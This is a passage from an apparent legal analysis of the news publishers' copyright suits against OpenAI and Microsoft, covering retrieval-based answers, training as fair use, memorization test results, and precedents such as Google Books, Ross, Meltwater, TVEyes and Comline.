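In the council example, this would mean that OpenAI's copying usually stopped at the third row of the table. If so, most of the publishers' claims about Browse concern a line or two of each article. That is much less than the phrase "copying news articles" suggests, and it resembles the snippets that the Second Circuit allowed in the Google Books case. Blocking OpenAI's browsing software would not have prevented this copying, because the text came from Bing and OpenAI never contacted the publisher's site.

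But the percentage counts search results, and a single answer can involve many of them. Suppose that for every answer, Bing returns ten articles, all from the publishers in this case, and ChatGPT opens one. OpenAI could then truthfully report that 90 percent of the alleged copies were snippets, even though every answer used a full article from one of the publishers. The real figure implies that ChatGPT opened fewer than one in 25 of the results at issue, but it does not show how many answers relied on an article from the News Plaintiffs.

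A percentage also doesn't show how many pages OpenAI did fetch. If the publishers allege a million instances, the remaining share could be almost 40,000 pages. If they allege 100 million, it could be almost four million, which would make a very different case for damages and perhaps for market harm.

If Bing's snippet reads "the council voted 5–2 to close the Elm Street library", a language model could answer the resident's question from the snippet alone. OpenAI says that it used the snippets to choose pages, but there is little technical reason for a model not to use an answer that appears in one. The answer would use little of the newspaper's text, though the resident would have no more need to visit the newspaper than if OpenAI had fetched the whole story.

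The figure is not about Copilot. Microsoft can have an article without requesting the page from the publisher, because the crawler may already have collected it. A low rate of page requests would therefore show much less about Microsoft's copying than about OpenAI's. This matters in the current round of motions because the publishers ask for judgment on retrieved answers only against Microsoft.

The publishers also dispute the evidence for any such count. In their July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of ChatGPT conversations so that nobody could search them, and replaced millions of the logs that the plaintiffs had requested for a sample of 20 million. They want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on that sample for any purpose and to find that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic grounding" on their articles.

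If Stein grants that request, the question of how often Browse used the articles could be decided against OpenAI without a trial. If he refuses, the 96 percent figure will be more useful to OpenAI, but the publishers can still argue about the pages Browse fetched. The accusations remain unproven.

### The alleged sale of the Bing index

The publishers also make allegations about the index itself. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026) summarizes them from the redacted brief released on October 16. According to the publishers, Microsoft supplied OpenAI with a copy of the index between 2019 and 2022, in an arrangement code-named Project Taxi. They say Microsoft then built and ran a crawler for OpenAI, called Project Mango, and told its staff to keep it secret.

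The redactions hide what OpenAI paid and how many pages the crawler collected. The publishers also allege that an OpenAI researcher told Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall". PayAuthors treats all of this as allegation, and no court has ruled on it.

In the authors' case, Microsoft says that it provided "portions" of the index at OpenAI's request. It says that OpenAI used the early portions for experiments on whether web pages would improve its models, and that this was a step in training. The companies and the publishers seem to agree that Microsoft gave OpenAI some data, but disagree about how much it gave and what that means.

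Microsoft also argues that the evidence does not establish whether the transferred data contained the authors' books. The authors' expert claims to have found eight of their works in an earlier portion of the data and 24 in a later one. Such a search would probably find news articles much more often, because newspapers publish on the web and most authors do not put their books there.

These allegations matter more for training than for live answers. The alleged transfer of the index ended in 2022, and OpenAI did not introduce Browse until 2023. The publishers' claims about Project Taxi, even if all true, do not show that OpenAI answered users' questions from that copy of the index. The later crawler's purpose is less clear from the public summary, so it should not be counted as evidence about Browse either.

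The allegations show how one copy can serve several purposes. A newspaper might have let bingbot collect its articles so people could find them in Bing. Copilot might then have used the same articles to write answers, and Microsoft might also have passed them to OpenAI for training. Under the Warhol decision, each of those uses would need its own justification. Microsoft replies that the transfer should be treated as part of training and judged by the same standard.

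### How this differs from training

Training also begins with copying whole pages, but the developer collects them in bulk rather than in response to a question. OpenAI used a filtered version of the archive compiled by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied billions of web pages, and built other datasets of its own. OpenAI's software extracts the readable text from each page's code. The developer then splits the text into tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to make it better at predicting the next token.

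Microsoft reports that the disclosed training sets of leading models grew from two trillion tokens in 2023 to roughly 18 trillion by late 2024. The 700-word article about the library might be 900 tokens, or about one part in 20 billion of the 18-trillion-token set. This fits the Alliance's point that a single article matters far more to retrieval than to training.

Publishers also refuse training and live retrieval in different ways. OpenAI uses separate software for training and for Browse, and says publishers can block each through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. But the Southern District of New York's *Opinion and Order* (2025) records Ziff Davis's allegation that OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, copied its sites despite such instructions. Microsoft told Stein that the publishers had "every ability to opt out of web grounding", according to MLex's *Microsoft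 moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026).

| | Training | Browse | Copilot grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the model's release, whatever users later ask | Mostly after a user asks a question | Microsoft crawls the page in advance and uses the text after a question |
| Text copied | Whole articles, among trillions of tokens | A snippet from each result, and the page and an excerpt for the few that ChatGPT opens | Up to the whole article in the index, and relevant text for the model |
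| Storage | In training datasets; the publishers say that the model's parameters also contain copies of some articles, which the companies deny | The software needs the page for one answer, but OpenAI could keep it longer | In the index for as long as Bing lists the page |
| Output | Usually new text, with rare word-for-word passages | An answer with links and, according to OpenAI, a limit on words from each source | An answer that can draw on several pages; the complaints include whole articles from 2024 |
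| Means of refusal | Block GPTBot, which does not remove articles from datasets that OpenAI already has | Block OpenAI's browsing software, although snippets can still arrive through Bing | Opt out of grounding, which Microsoft says publishers can do |

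## Whether training on news articles is fair use

The Alliance's first claim is that companies may not train models on news articles without permission. OpenAI finished this copying before any user asked ChatGPT a question. OpenAI argues that the copying gave the articles a new purpose, that news consists mostly of facts, and that its models are built to write new text rather than display existing text. The publishers dispute all three points. Stein also has decisions from other courts to consider, including the first ruling on AI training by a federal appeals court, issued a month before the Alliance filed its brief.

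### What the articles were for

OpenAI says the publishers wrote their articles to engage human readers, while it used the articles to extract patterns of language and facts about the world so that its models could understand language and produce new text. It says it collected writing of every kind and did not seek out news, because it wanted a "generalist" model that could switch between many tasks. According to PayAuthors' summary of their October filing, the News Plaintiffs reply that OpenAI shared their purpose of delivering news to readers.

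That is an odd description of training, because nobody reads anything while a company trains a model, and the finished model contains no information about events after its training data ends. Many of the articles are also very old. OpenAI says that the Times published over 95 percent of its works in the case before OpenAI was founded in November 2015, and two-thirds of them before 1981. Training a model on articles that old does not deliver news in the usual sense.

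The publishers could argue instead that both uses inform people about events, including past ones, since the Times sells access to its archive. But almost anything shares a purpose with a newspaper if the purpose is described broadly enough, and this description would also cover teaching history.

OpenAI's account also has a difficulty, because at least some of the articles' value to the company was in what they reported. OpenAI says its models can tell a user how the Giants won the pennant in 1951, in bullet points or as anecdotes from the bleachers. A model can learn grammar from almost any text, but to learn about the 1951 Giants it needs text about them, and newspapers are an obvious source.

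OpenAI answers that nobody owns facts. It quotes a 2025 opinion in which Stein wrote that two works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. That argument works well against a complaint about what ChatGPT tells its users, but it doesn't fully answer a complaint about training. OpenAI had to copy the reporters' sentences to get at the facts, and it needs fair use to excuse that copying.

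### Whether OpenAI needed news

The companies' experts admitted that the models did not need news to generalize, so the publishers argue that nothing justified copying it under Warhol. This is in tension with their argument about purpose, because if OpenAI trained its models to deliver news, then news articles were surely useful for that. The publishers can reconcile the two by saying that OpenAI wanted news for its content and did not need it for learning language, but they then have to show that OpenAI did want it. The Times's original complaint offered some evidence, saying that nytimes.com was the largest proprietary source in one filtered dataset drawn from Common Crawl, and the third largest overall after Wikipedia and a database of patents. But Common Crawl collects the web without singling out newspapers, so the figure may reflect only how much the Times has published online.

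Another problem with the argument from necessity is that any group of copyright owners could make it. A model would probably learn to generalize without news, but it would probably also do so without cookbooks, film reviews or travel forums, as long as the developer kept everything else. If each group could defeat fair use by showing that its own works were dispensable, the developer would need permission from all of them, even though it could not build the model if it left out all their works. To avoid this result, a judge might ask instead whether OpenAI needed a large and varied body of text, which OpenAI could show more easily. A judge who reads Warhol strictly might ask why text that OpenAI could have used freely or licensed would not have been enough.

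### Facts and whole articles

OpenAI has a stronger argument on the second factor. It quotes a leading copyright treatise for the view that newspapers "typically contain little expression", and its examples include a list of Colorado snow totals for October 19, 2023, which few people would call creative. But the publishers assert rights in millions of works, including investigations, reviews and columns, in which the writing is a large part of what readers pay for. The factor probably favors OpenAI on average, but courts seldom give it much weight.

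The publishers emphasize that OpenAI copied whole articles. OpenAI accepts that it may have, but says this doesn't matter. It argues that the Second Circuit asked in the Google Books case how much of a work the public could see, and that OpenAI designed its models not to show protected text. If that standard applies, the third fair use factor depends on how often the models repeat articles anyway, which both sides have tested.

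### Two California decisions about books

No court has yet decided whether training a chatbot on news is fair use. The closest decisions for OpenAI are about books, which usually get more protection than news under the second fair use factor.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The company had bought and scanned print books, and had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were both fair use. He refused to extend fair use to the pirated copies, which Anthropic had kept in a permanent library, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. OpenAI quotes his description of the technology as "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes".

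The writers in that case did not claim that Claude gave users infringing text. The news publishers do claim this about ChatGPT, so Alsup's decision doesn't cover all of their case. Alsup also considered the pirated library separately from the training, which could help the publishers. If Stein believes their allegation that someone at OpenAI found a way around the Times's paywall, he could find the training lawful and still hold OpenAI liable for how it got the text.

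Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after *Bartz*. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the use was highly transformative, and he found that Llama reproduced no more than about 50 words of any of the books, even when given prompts designed to extract their text. He ruled for Meta because the authors lacked evidence of market harm, but he thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would often be illegal. His decision affects only those 13 authors.

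OpenAI fairly quotes Chhabria as saying there is "no serious question" about the first factor, a point on which he and Alsup agreed despite disagreeing about much else. Treating *Kadrey* as general approval for training is less fair, because Chhabria came close to inviting future plaintiffs to bring better evidence. The case over MosaicML's models, in which the Alliance filed its August brief, also concerns books, and because it is also in a California federal court, a decision there would not bind Stein either.

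### The Third Circuit's decision in Ross

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled for the Alliance's side in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, rejecting Ross's fair use defense. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that this was the first US appeals court ruling on AI training.

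Judge Stephanos Bibas largely denied summary judgment in the case in 2023, but he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025). *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), an account of that ruling on Sag's website, described the technology as "a decidedly niche application".

Ross built a search engine that answered lawyers' plain-language questions with passages from about ten million court opinions, which are in the public domain. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". According to Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the contractor's staff based the questions on thousands of headnotes written by Westlaw's editors. The "great" passages were most often ones that Westlaw had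 already linked to those headnotes, so Ross's software learned from the editors' judgment as well as their wording.

Ross argued that its purpose was different because its users never saw a headnote. Montgomery-Reeves conceded that training "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use" (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). But she called the use "minimally transformative at best" because Ross had trained its software to benefit a legal research platform, and Westlaw is also a legal research platform.

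Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains how she dealt with the precedents that AI companies like to cite. Google's book search could lead readers to buy the books, while Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. In several software cases, the copier had to copy to make its program work with someone else's. Ross could have written its questions from the free court opinions, but it used the headnotes because they were quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," she wrote.

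The third factor also weighed against Ross. Ross had taken less than 0.1% of Westlaw's headnotes, but the court counted each headnote as a complete work and found that Ross had needed none of them. Bibas had found that this factor favored Ross, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. This change matters to OpenAI because its own third-factor argument relies on users not seeing the copied articles.

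### How far Ross helps the publishers

The publishers can use two parts of this reasoning. If a court judges training by the product it leads to, OpenAI can't win the first fair use factor just by pointing out that nobody reads the training data. And if convenience isn't enough to justify copying, the experts' admission about news content becomes more damaging.

The facts are much less helpful to them. Before the argument, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's software generated nothing, that the headnotes were not very creative, and that Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner than Meta, Anthropic or OpenAI does. Ross advertised against Westlaw, set its prices in line with Westlaw's, and won over some law firms, so the competition was clear without economic analysis.

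The Third Circuit judged Ross's training by the single product that Ross sold. If Stein does the same with OpenAI, he has to consider a product with hundreds of uses, only a few of which it shares with a newspaper. ChatGPT writes computer code, plans holidays and explains tax forms. It also answers questions about the news, but a model does that badly without a web search. This range of uses looks like a good argument for OpenAI on training. The argument would be weaker for a chatbot that a company had trained mainly on news and sold as a news service.

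Stein also does not have to follow the Third Circuit, which has no authority over New York. He is bound by the Second Circuit's Google Books decision, which is more favorable to copying that users never see. Still, lawyers expect to test the reach of the Ross decision almost immediately in the pending AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Some supporters of fair use think the Third Circuit got Ross wrong. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect an expression when there are only a few ways to state the idea behind it. That rule may well apply to a headnote that restates a point of law in one sentence, and to a sentence in a news article saying that the council voted 5–2.

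### The government and the friends of the court

Before the Third Circuit ruled, Ross tried to benefit from the Justice Department's September 1 statement supporting OpenAI and Microsoft on training. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters told the court the statement did not support Ross's defense. Ross had lost by the end of the month.

This suggests that the government's support will not help OpenAI much if Stein concludes that ChatGPT substitutes for the publishers' work. The appeals court did not necessarily reject the government's view, because a judge can believe that training a general-purpose chatbot is fair use and still rule against a company that copied a competitor's work to take its customers.

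The outside briefs disagree about what to compare. Sag focuses on whether the copying communicates the author's expression to a new audience. If it does not, and no significant market harm outweighs this, Sag considers the copying fair use. Sag traces this principle through two decades of cases, including ones about a plagiarism detector that stored students' essays and a library database that let people search the text of books. In Sag's view, *Bartz* and *Kadrey* applied the same principle to language models.

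The Copyright Alliance reads the recent decisions very differently. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, treats the Third Circuit's analysis as a threat to companies like OpenAI, even though Ross's software was not generative.

Ross shows where the two approaches differ. Ross never communicated a headnote to a user, so it met the first half of Sag's test, but the Third Circuit found its use barely transformative. Sag could explain the result by the harm to Westlaw's market, which his test also considers. But the Third Circuit considered the shared purpose under the first factor, where Sag's principle seems to favor Ross. Sag's brief, filed a month after the decision, cites it only once, when discussing lawful access to works rather than transformative use. This is a gap in an otherwise useful brief, because a judge who has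 just read the Third Circuit's opinion will want to know why it doesn't apply.

Sag's more practical advice to Stein is to judge whether a use is transformative by what a model produces under realistic conditions. The parties have a great deal of evidence about that.

### How often the models repeat articles

A model regurgitates when it outputs text from its training data word for word. OpenAI's motion describes several attempts to measure this, some by its own expert and some by the publishers'.

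| Test | Who ran it | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of real chats | OpenAI's expert | Looked for the publishers' works in 20 million ChatGPT logs | 24 matches |
| Other searches for matches | Publishers' experts | Several separate analyses | Rates from 0.000002 to 0.00011 percent |
| Prompts about articles | OpenAI's expert | Over 68,000 outputs about 710 randomly chosen works | No matches |
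| Adversarial prompts | OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 attempts to extract 19 works, one from each outlet | 2.3 percent of the text on average |
| Forced extraction | Experts for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts, with non-public models and special settings | Parts of under 2.6 percent of the works; on average, under 4.4 percent of the text of each |

Twenty-four matches in 20 million chats is 0.00012 percent, or about one chat in 830,000. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models. If each of them had one chat a day, ChatGPT would repeat some of these publishers' text about 1,200 times a day at that rate. That is still a tiny share of ChatGPT use, and it would be hard to argue from it that people use the model to read old articles.

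The publishers' highest rate is almost the same as OpenAI's, which makes the figure more believable. Their lowest rate, 0.000002 percent, is one match in 50 million, which is impossible in a sample of 20 million chats. The expert must have used a larger sample or counted something smaller than a whole chat, such as each message, so the rates in the table may not be directly comparable. OpenAI also says the longest matches were 29 words in one analysis and 43 in another, about the length of a long sentence.

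This rate depends on the sample, which the publishers say OpenAI spoiled by deleting some conversations and replacing others. If the missing chats contained unusually many matches, the true rate could be higher. But the error would have to be enormous to make regurgitation common, since even a rate a thousand times higher would be about one chat in 830.

### What the artificial tests add

The test of 710 works was closer to a laboratory experiment. OpenAI's expert collected an average of about 96 outputs for each work and found no regurgitation. Finding none in a random sample of this size means, with 95 percent confidence, that the same prompts would produce a match for fewer than about one work in 240. This is good evidence that regurgitation is rare, but it cannot show that it never happens. The publishers assert rights in more than 10.8 million works, and one in 240 of those is about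 45,000.

The adversarial test used a much smaller sample but almost 500 prompts per article. The average of 2.3 percent is 16 words of a 700-word article, but it might hide a lot of variation. If the model had reproduced 44 percent of one article and nothing of the other 18, the average would be the same. This is a realistic worry because models memorize unevenly. Computer scientists led by A. Feder Cooper found that one of Meta's Llama models had memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, and much less of most other books. An article that hundreds of websites have copied is probably at greater risk of being memorized than a school board report that appeared once.

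The publishers' experts used 250 million prompts, along with versions of the models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users can't get. OpenAI calls these attempts extreme, which is accurate if the question is what users see. But the publishers also say that the models themselves contain copies of some articles, and extreme methods make sense for testing that claim because stored copies may not show up in ordinary use. If a model repeats a passage from an article without looking it up, that is evidence that the model has stored the passage in some form.

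The percentages are small, but the Times alone asserts rights in about six million works, and 2.6 percent of that is 156,000. That is an upper limit, and the experts recovered only fragments of the works they found. Even so, the results make it difficult for OpenAI to say that its models learned only patterns and facts.

OpenAI compares the 4.4 percent with the Google Books case, which the authors lost even though their researchers recovered 16 percent of a book from Google's snippets. The comparison helps OpenAI because Google deliberately displayed the authors' exact words to anyone who searched, while OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for old articles. The Second Circuit also accepted that some lost sales would not defeat fair use unless the effect on the market was significant. But the 4.4 percent is an average across many works, so the figure for some articles may be well over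 16 percent.

Together, the tests support OpenAI on training. They measure what models remember, while the publishers' strongest evidence of copying in answers comes from chatbots that had just retrieved an article, as when Copilot reproduced a Chicago Tribune story in full in 2024. The tests cover only OpenAI's models, so Stein can't use the rates to judge Microsoft's Copilot.

### Why the figures leave out paraphrase

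The publishers say that ChatGPT closely summarizes their articles as well as copying them word for word. A search for identical words will miss almost all of this summarizing. For example, a reporter might write, "A retired librarian wept in the front row as the mayor read out the result." ChatGPT might then tell a user that a former library worker was in tears near the front while the mayor announced the vote. A search for long runs of shared words would find nothing, although a reader who knew the article would recognize it at once.

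A better test would be difficult to design. An expert could use software that looks for similar meaning instead of identical words, but it would also flag articles by two reporters who covered the same meeting independently. To separate borrowed expression from shared facts, someone would have to compare the texts closely and check whether ChatGPT had also followed the reporter's choice and order of details, which nobody can do for 20 million chats.

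Stein has not treated all summaries alike. His 2025 opinion on shared facts helps OpenAI, but in October of that year he also allowed authors to pursue a claim over ChatGPT's detailed summaries of novels, including George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. A plot summary takes something the novelist invented, while a summary of a news article may take only events, such as the council's vote, that the reporter did not invent. The publishers therefore need to find summaries that take more than the events, and OpenAI's count of 24 matches doesn't show how many of those there are.

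Even when the publishers find one, they may struggle to connect it with training. A model that describes a famous court case might have learned about it from the Times, from 50 other newspapers or from Wikipedia, and its parameters don't record which. The publishers would have to point to a detail or phrase that appeared only in one of their articles.

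## Whether answers built from retrieved articles have a new purpose

An answer is much easier to connect to a particular article when the chatbot has just retrieved that article. OpenAI and Microsoft then have to show that copying the article was fair use. If Judge Stein agrees with the Alliance that the answer serves the same purpose as the article, the first fair use factor could count against retrieval even if it favors training.

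### OpenAI's argument from facts

OpenAI starts from the rule that copyright does not protect facts, so anyone may repeat them, including a company that did none of the reporting. Its lawyers' examples include the New York Philharmonic's choice of music director, a high for the Dow and the battery life of a new iPhone.

OpenAI then argues that Browse has to copy a page to find the facts on it, but that the user never sees the copy, only an answer in ChatGPT's own words. Because the user receives only facts, which nobody owns, OpenAI says the copying is fair. It adds that Browse, unlike a news article, is "an interactive research tool".

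Courts have accepted similar reasoning about software and databases. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a games company had copied Sega's code to learn how to make its games run on Sega's console. In *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), a company serving real estate brokers wanted property data that local tax assessors had entered into a copyrighted program. Both courts thought that a company could copy protected material to reach the unprotected material inside it. These decisions came from appeals courts in other parts of the country, so they do not bind Stein. But OpenAI also cites *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025), in which the Second Circuit listed the justifications that courts have accepted for copying. It found none in that case, where a website had published a photographer's picture.

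The software cases fit retrieval better than training. Accolade had to copy Sega's code to learn what it needed. Likewise, if only one newspaper sent a reporter to last night's council meeting, Browse has to copy that newspaper's story to report the result. The publishers' argument that OpenAI could have used other text is therefore weak for retrieval, although they can still argue that OpenAI could have bought a license.

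The Second Circuit has been less tolerant of internal copying by people. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), it ruled against an oil company whose scientists had photocopied whole journal articles for their own files. The court rejected fair use even though the scientists presumably cared more about the findings than the prose and Texaco was not selling the copies. One reason was that publishers had a practical way to sell photocopying licenses. OpenAI can reply that the scientists kept their copies to read later, while Browse may need a page only for a moment. The decision still binds Stein, and it weakens the argument that a copy is fair whenever the copier wants only the facts.

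### Whether the user is getting the news

According to PayAuthors, the publishers say that grounding an answer in their articles serves the articles' original purpose of delivering news to readers. This description fits retrieval much better than training, where it was odd. A resident who asks Copilot about last night's vote wants the same news, at the same time, as someone who opens the newspaper's website.

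MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers quoted Microsoft's lead counsel as saying the advantage of AI chatbots is that "they are actually designed to answer your question" instead of giving a list of links. Search engines have often won fair use cases because they send people to the source. The lawyer's remark helps the publishers because the advantage it describes makes that visit unnecessary.

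But a shared purpose is not enough for infringement. Rival newspapers can cover the same meeting, for example. The publishers must also show that someone copied their expression, and a chatbot's internal copy of the page meets that requirement even when its answer contains only facts. OpenAI therefore wants Judge Stein to assess the internal copy based on the answer, while the publishers emphasize that OpenAI copied the article to produce that answer.

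The purpose also depends on the question. OpenAI's main example is a user who asks when a museum opens. Answering that hardly serves a newspaper's purpose, but answering a question about a council vote does. The Supreme Court judged one particular use of Warhol's portrait, and Stein could follow its example by distinguishing between kinds of questions, but OpenAI has asked him for one ruling on Browse as a whole. People use Browse for both research and news, so neither "research tool" nor "news service" describes it accurately.

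### What Google Books allowed

OpenAI's best precedent is the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015). Google had scanned more than 20 million books from research libraries and kept their full text. Most were nonfiction and out of print. Anyone could search for a word, see which books contained it and read up to three snippets from each, every snippet about an eighth of a page. Google showed searchers no advertisements.

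Judge Pierre Leval called the search function "highly transformative" because it gave people information about the books, such as which ones mentioned a certain word. The snippets made this information more useful. Leval imagined someone looking for books about Einstein's theories who finds one with 39 mentions of "Einstein". If a snippet shows that Einstein is the author's cat, the searcher can skip the book. Google copied every word, but it needed complete copies for the search and showed the public very little of them.

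This supports OpenAI's argument about copies that users never see. Leval also discussed a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio and finds the year in a snippet. The book's author might lose a sale, but Leval wrote that Google "would be entitled" to answer the student's question using the book, because copyright does not protect the date. This example would closely match OpenAI's description of Browse if the student had asked when a hurricane would make landfall.

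However, Google gave people information about books, mostly to help them decide which ones to read, whereas a chatbot tells people what an article reports. Leval opened his opinion by saying that the dispute "tests the boundaries of fair use", and Google's service was much more restricted than Browse. Google permanently hid one snippet on every page and one page in every ten, and repeating a search produced the same three snippets.

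Google also turned snippets off for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, because one snippet was likely to satisfy the searcher's need. A 300-word news story may be more like a dictionary entry than a biography of Roosevelt. OpenAI built Browse to satisfy the user's need, which is the result Google tried to prevent for short works. OpenAI can reply that a good answer from Browse, unlike a snippet of a poem, contains only facts and not the writer's words.

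### News excerpts and television clips

The publishers have better precedents in two cases about companies that charged customers for help following the news. In *The Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc*, Judge Denise Cote (2013) ruled on a monitoring service for businesses, nonprofits and government agencies. Meltwater's crawlers visited about 162,000 news websites a day. When an article contained a customer's keyword, Meltwater sent the headline, a link, up to 300 characters from the opening and about 140 characters around the keyword. The Associated Press (AP) sued over 33 of its articles.

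Meltwater compared itself to a search engine. Cote assumed that search engines are transformative, but she looked for evidence that Meltwater worked like one. Its customers clicked through to the 33 articles 0.08 percent of the time. News companies supporting the AP cited a report that put the rate for Google News at 56 percent. The two rates may not be comparable, and Cote acknowledged that a rate for each whole news report might be more revealing than one for each excerpt, but Meltwater had refused to hand over better data. One of its employees had also recommended telling customers that an excerpt "saves you time so you don't have to read the full article". Cote concluded that the service was a substitute for AP's licensed news and rejected its fair use defense.

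Copilot and Meltwater both use crawlers to build an index of news articles, then select the text that seems relevant to a customer. Meltwater delivered the AP's own words "without adding any commentary or insight", but a chatbot may combine several reports or explain them to someone who doesn't know the subject. This is a good reason to treat a chatbot more favorably than Meltwater. Including links is a weaker reason, because Meltwater provided links too and hardly anyone used them.

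Stein does not have to follow Cote's decision, because she is a trial judge in the same court, but he must follow *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels and made their transcripts searchable. Subscribers who found a mention of their company could watch up to ten minutes of the broadcast and save or share the clip. Fox sued, but it did not challenge the search function on appeal.

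The Second Circuit thought TVEyes's service was somewhat transformative because it helped people find and watch the relevant part of a broadcast. It rejected fair use anyway, because TVEyes gave subscribers nearly everything they wanted from Fox's programs and deprived Fox of money it could have earned by licensing them. Stein could therefore accept everything OpenAI says about the convenience of Browse and still rule for the publishers.

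But a written answer can give the facts without the reporter's expression, while a clip of Fox News always includes Fox's pictures and its presenters' words. OpenAI's September motion cites neither TVEyes nor Texaco, and it cites Meltwater only on robots.txt. If OpenAI wants to rely on this difference, it will have to explain it in another brief or at oral argument.

### When a summary takes more than facts

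A reporter's expression can include the choice and order of details, if these are original, as well as the exact sentences. To prove that a summary infringes, a publisher has to show that material in the summary was copied from the article and that the two are "substantially similar" in the parts copyright protects. The usual test is whether an ordinary reader would think one came from the other. For a news article, the judge first has to set aside the facts.

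The Second Circuit applied these rules to news summaries in *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999). Comline sold English abstracts of business news, many taken from a Japanese newspaper company's articles. The court found that most of the disputed abstracts infringed because they followed the articles closely and were largely translations. But it cleared an abstract that presented the facts "in a different arrangement, with a different sentence structure and different phrasing".

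Comline is the closest of the four main precedents to RAG, since its customers received short accounts of the news in new words. OpenAI quotes the opinion's passage on rearranged facts, but the publishers can use the passage on abstracts that infringed. The comparison is weaker when a chatbot draws on several sources. OpenAI's motion describes ChatGPT reading fifty sources about hurricanes, and an answer that combined them all could hardly follow the structure of each. But if only one local newspaper covered a council meeting, a chatbot might follow its story as closely as Comline followed a Japanese article. The publishers' argument about copied structure may therefore be strongest for exclusive reporting.

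Stein has already ruled on some AI summaries. The Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR) alleged that ChatGPT and Copilot had produced unlawful "abridgments" of its articles. In an opinion for the Southern District of New York (2025), dated April 4, Stein compared the outputs with the articles and dismissed this part of CIR's claim with prejudice, so CIR can't refile it over the same summaries. The outputs were detailed summaries, usually in bullet points, and they differed from the articles "in style, tone, length, and sentence structure". Stein also quoted Comline's rule about rearranged facts.

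OpenAI now makes Stein's decision sound broader than it was by saying that he "already rejected" the publishers' claim that its models infringe by summarizing the facts in their articles. Stein ruled on the summaries in one exhibit to CIR's complaint, and he might reach a different conclusion about a summary that follows an article more closely. OpenAI itself says in a footnote that a claim about any particular output would need a separate analysis.

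He also did not decide fair use or consider the copies that Browse makes before it generates an answer. Even if the publishers lost on every CIR summary, they could still have a claim about those copies.

In the same opinion, Stein dismissed the Times's misappropriation claims, which could have protected the facts themselves. The Supreme Court had accepted such a claim in 1918, when it allowed the AP to stop a rival news service from taking its fresh news, although the AP did not own the facts. The Times complained that the chatbots were taking product recommendations from its review site, Wirecutter. Stein wrote that it "may well be true" that the companies misappropriated the recommendations, harmed the Times and avoided the cost of producing them, but he held that federal copyright law displaced these state-law claims. Under this ruling, the expense of an investigation, which the Alliance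 has emphasized, gives the publishers no separate right to its findings.

Another judge in Stein's court was more receptive to a claim about summaries. In February 2025, 14 news and magazine publishers sued Cohere, the Canadian company that makes the Command models. All 14 belong to the Alliance, according to the News/Media Alliance's *Judge Denies Cohere Motion to Dismiss*. The publishers objected to what they called "substitutive summaries". Cohere replied that many of the summaries put "the abstracted facts into new and original sentences", according to the opinion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025).

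On November 13, 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the publishers' claim against Cohere. She found that they had "adequately alleged" that the outputs were "quantitatively and qualitatively similar" to their articles, according to Tobitt (2025), in *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*. The publishers also alleged that Cohere's interface for developers could show the full text of retrieved articles. If so, Cohere could not argue, as OpenAI does, that the copies stay hidden.

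McMahon's decision does not show that Stein was wrong. She was deciding whether the case could continue, so she had to accept the publishers' factual allegations, and she did not decide whether the summaries were fair use. Miller Johnson's *Déjà Sue* (2025) describes the result as leaving a factual issue. Both judges looked at particular outputs, and the publishers' examples may have been closer to the articles than CIR's were. Judging individual outputs makes it difficult for either OpenAI or the publishers to get a single ruling on millions of answers.

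### The Copyright Office on retrieval

The U.S. Copyright Office also distinguished retrieval from training in its draft of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, published in May 2025. It wrote that training a model on a large and varied dataset "will often be transformative". It considered RAG separately because a RAG system picks out individual works relevant to a user's question.

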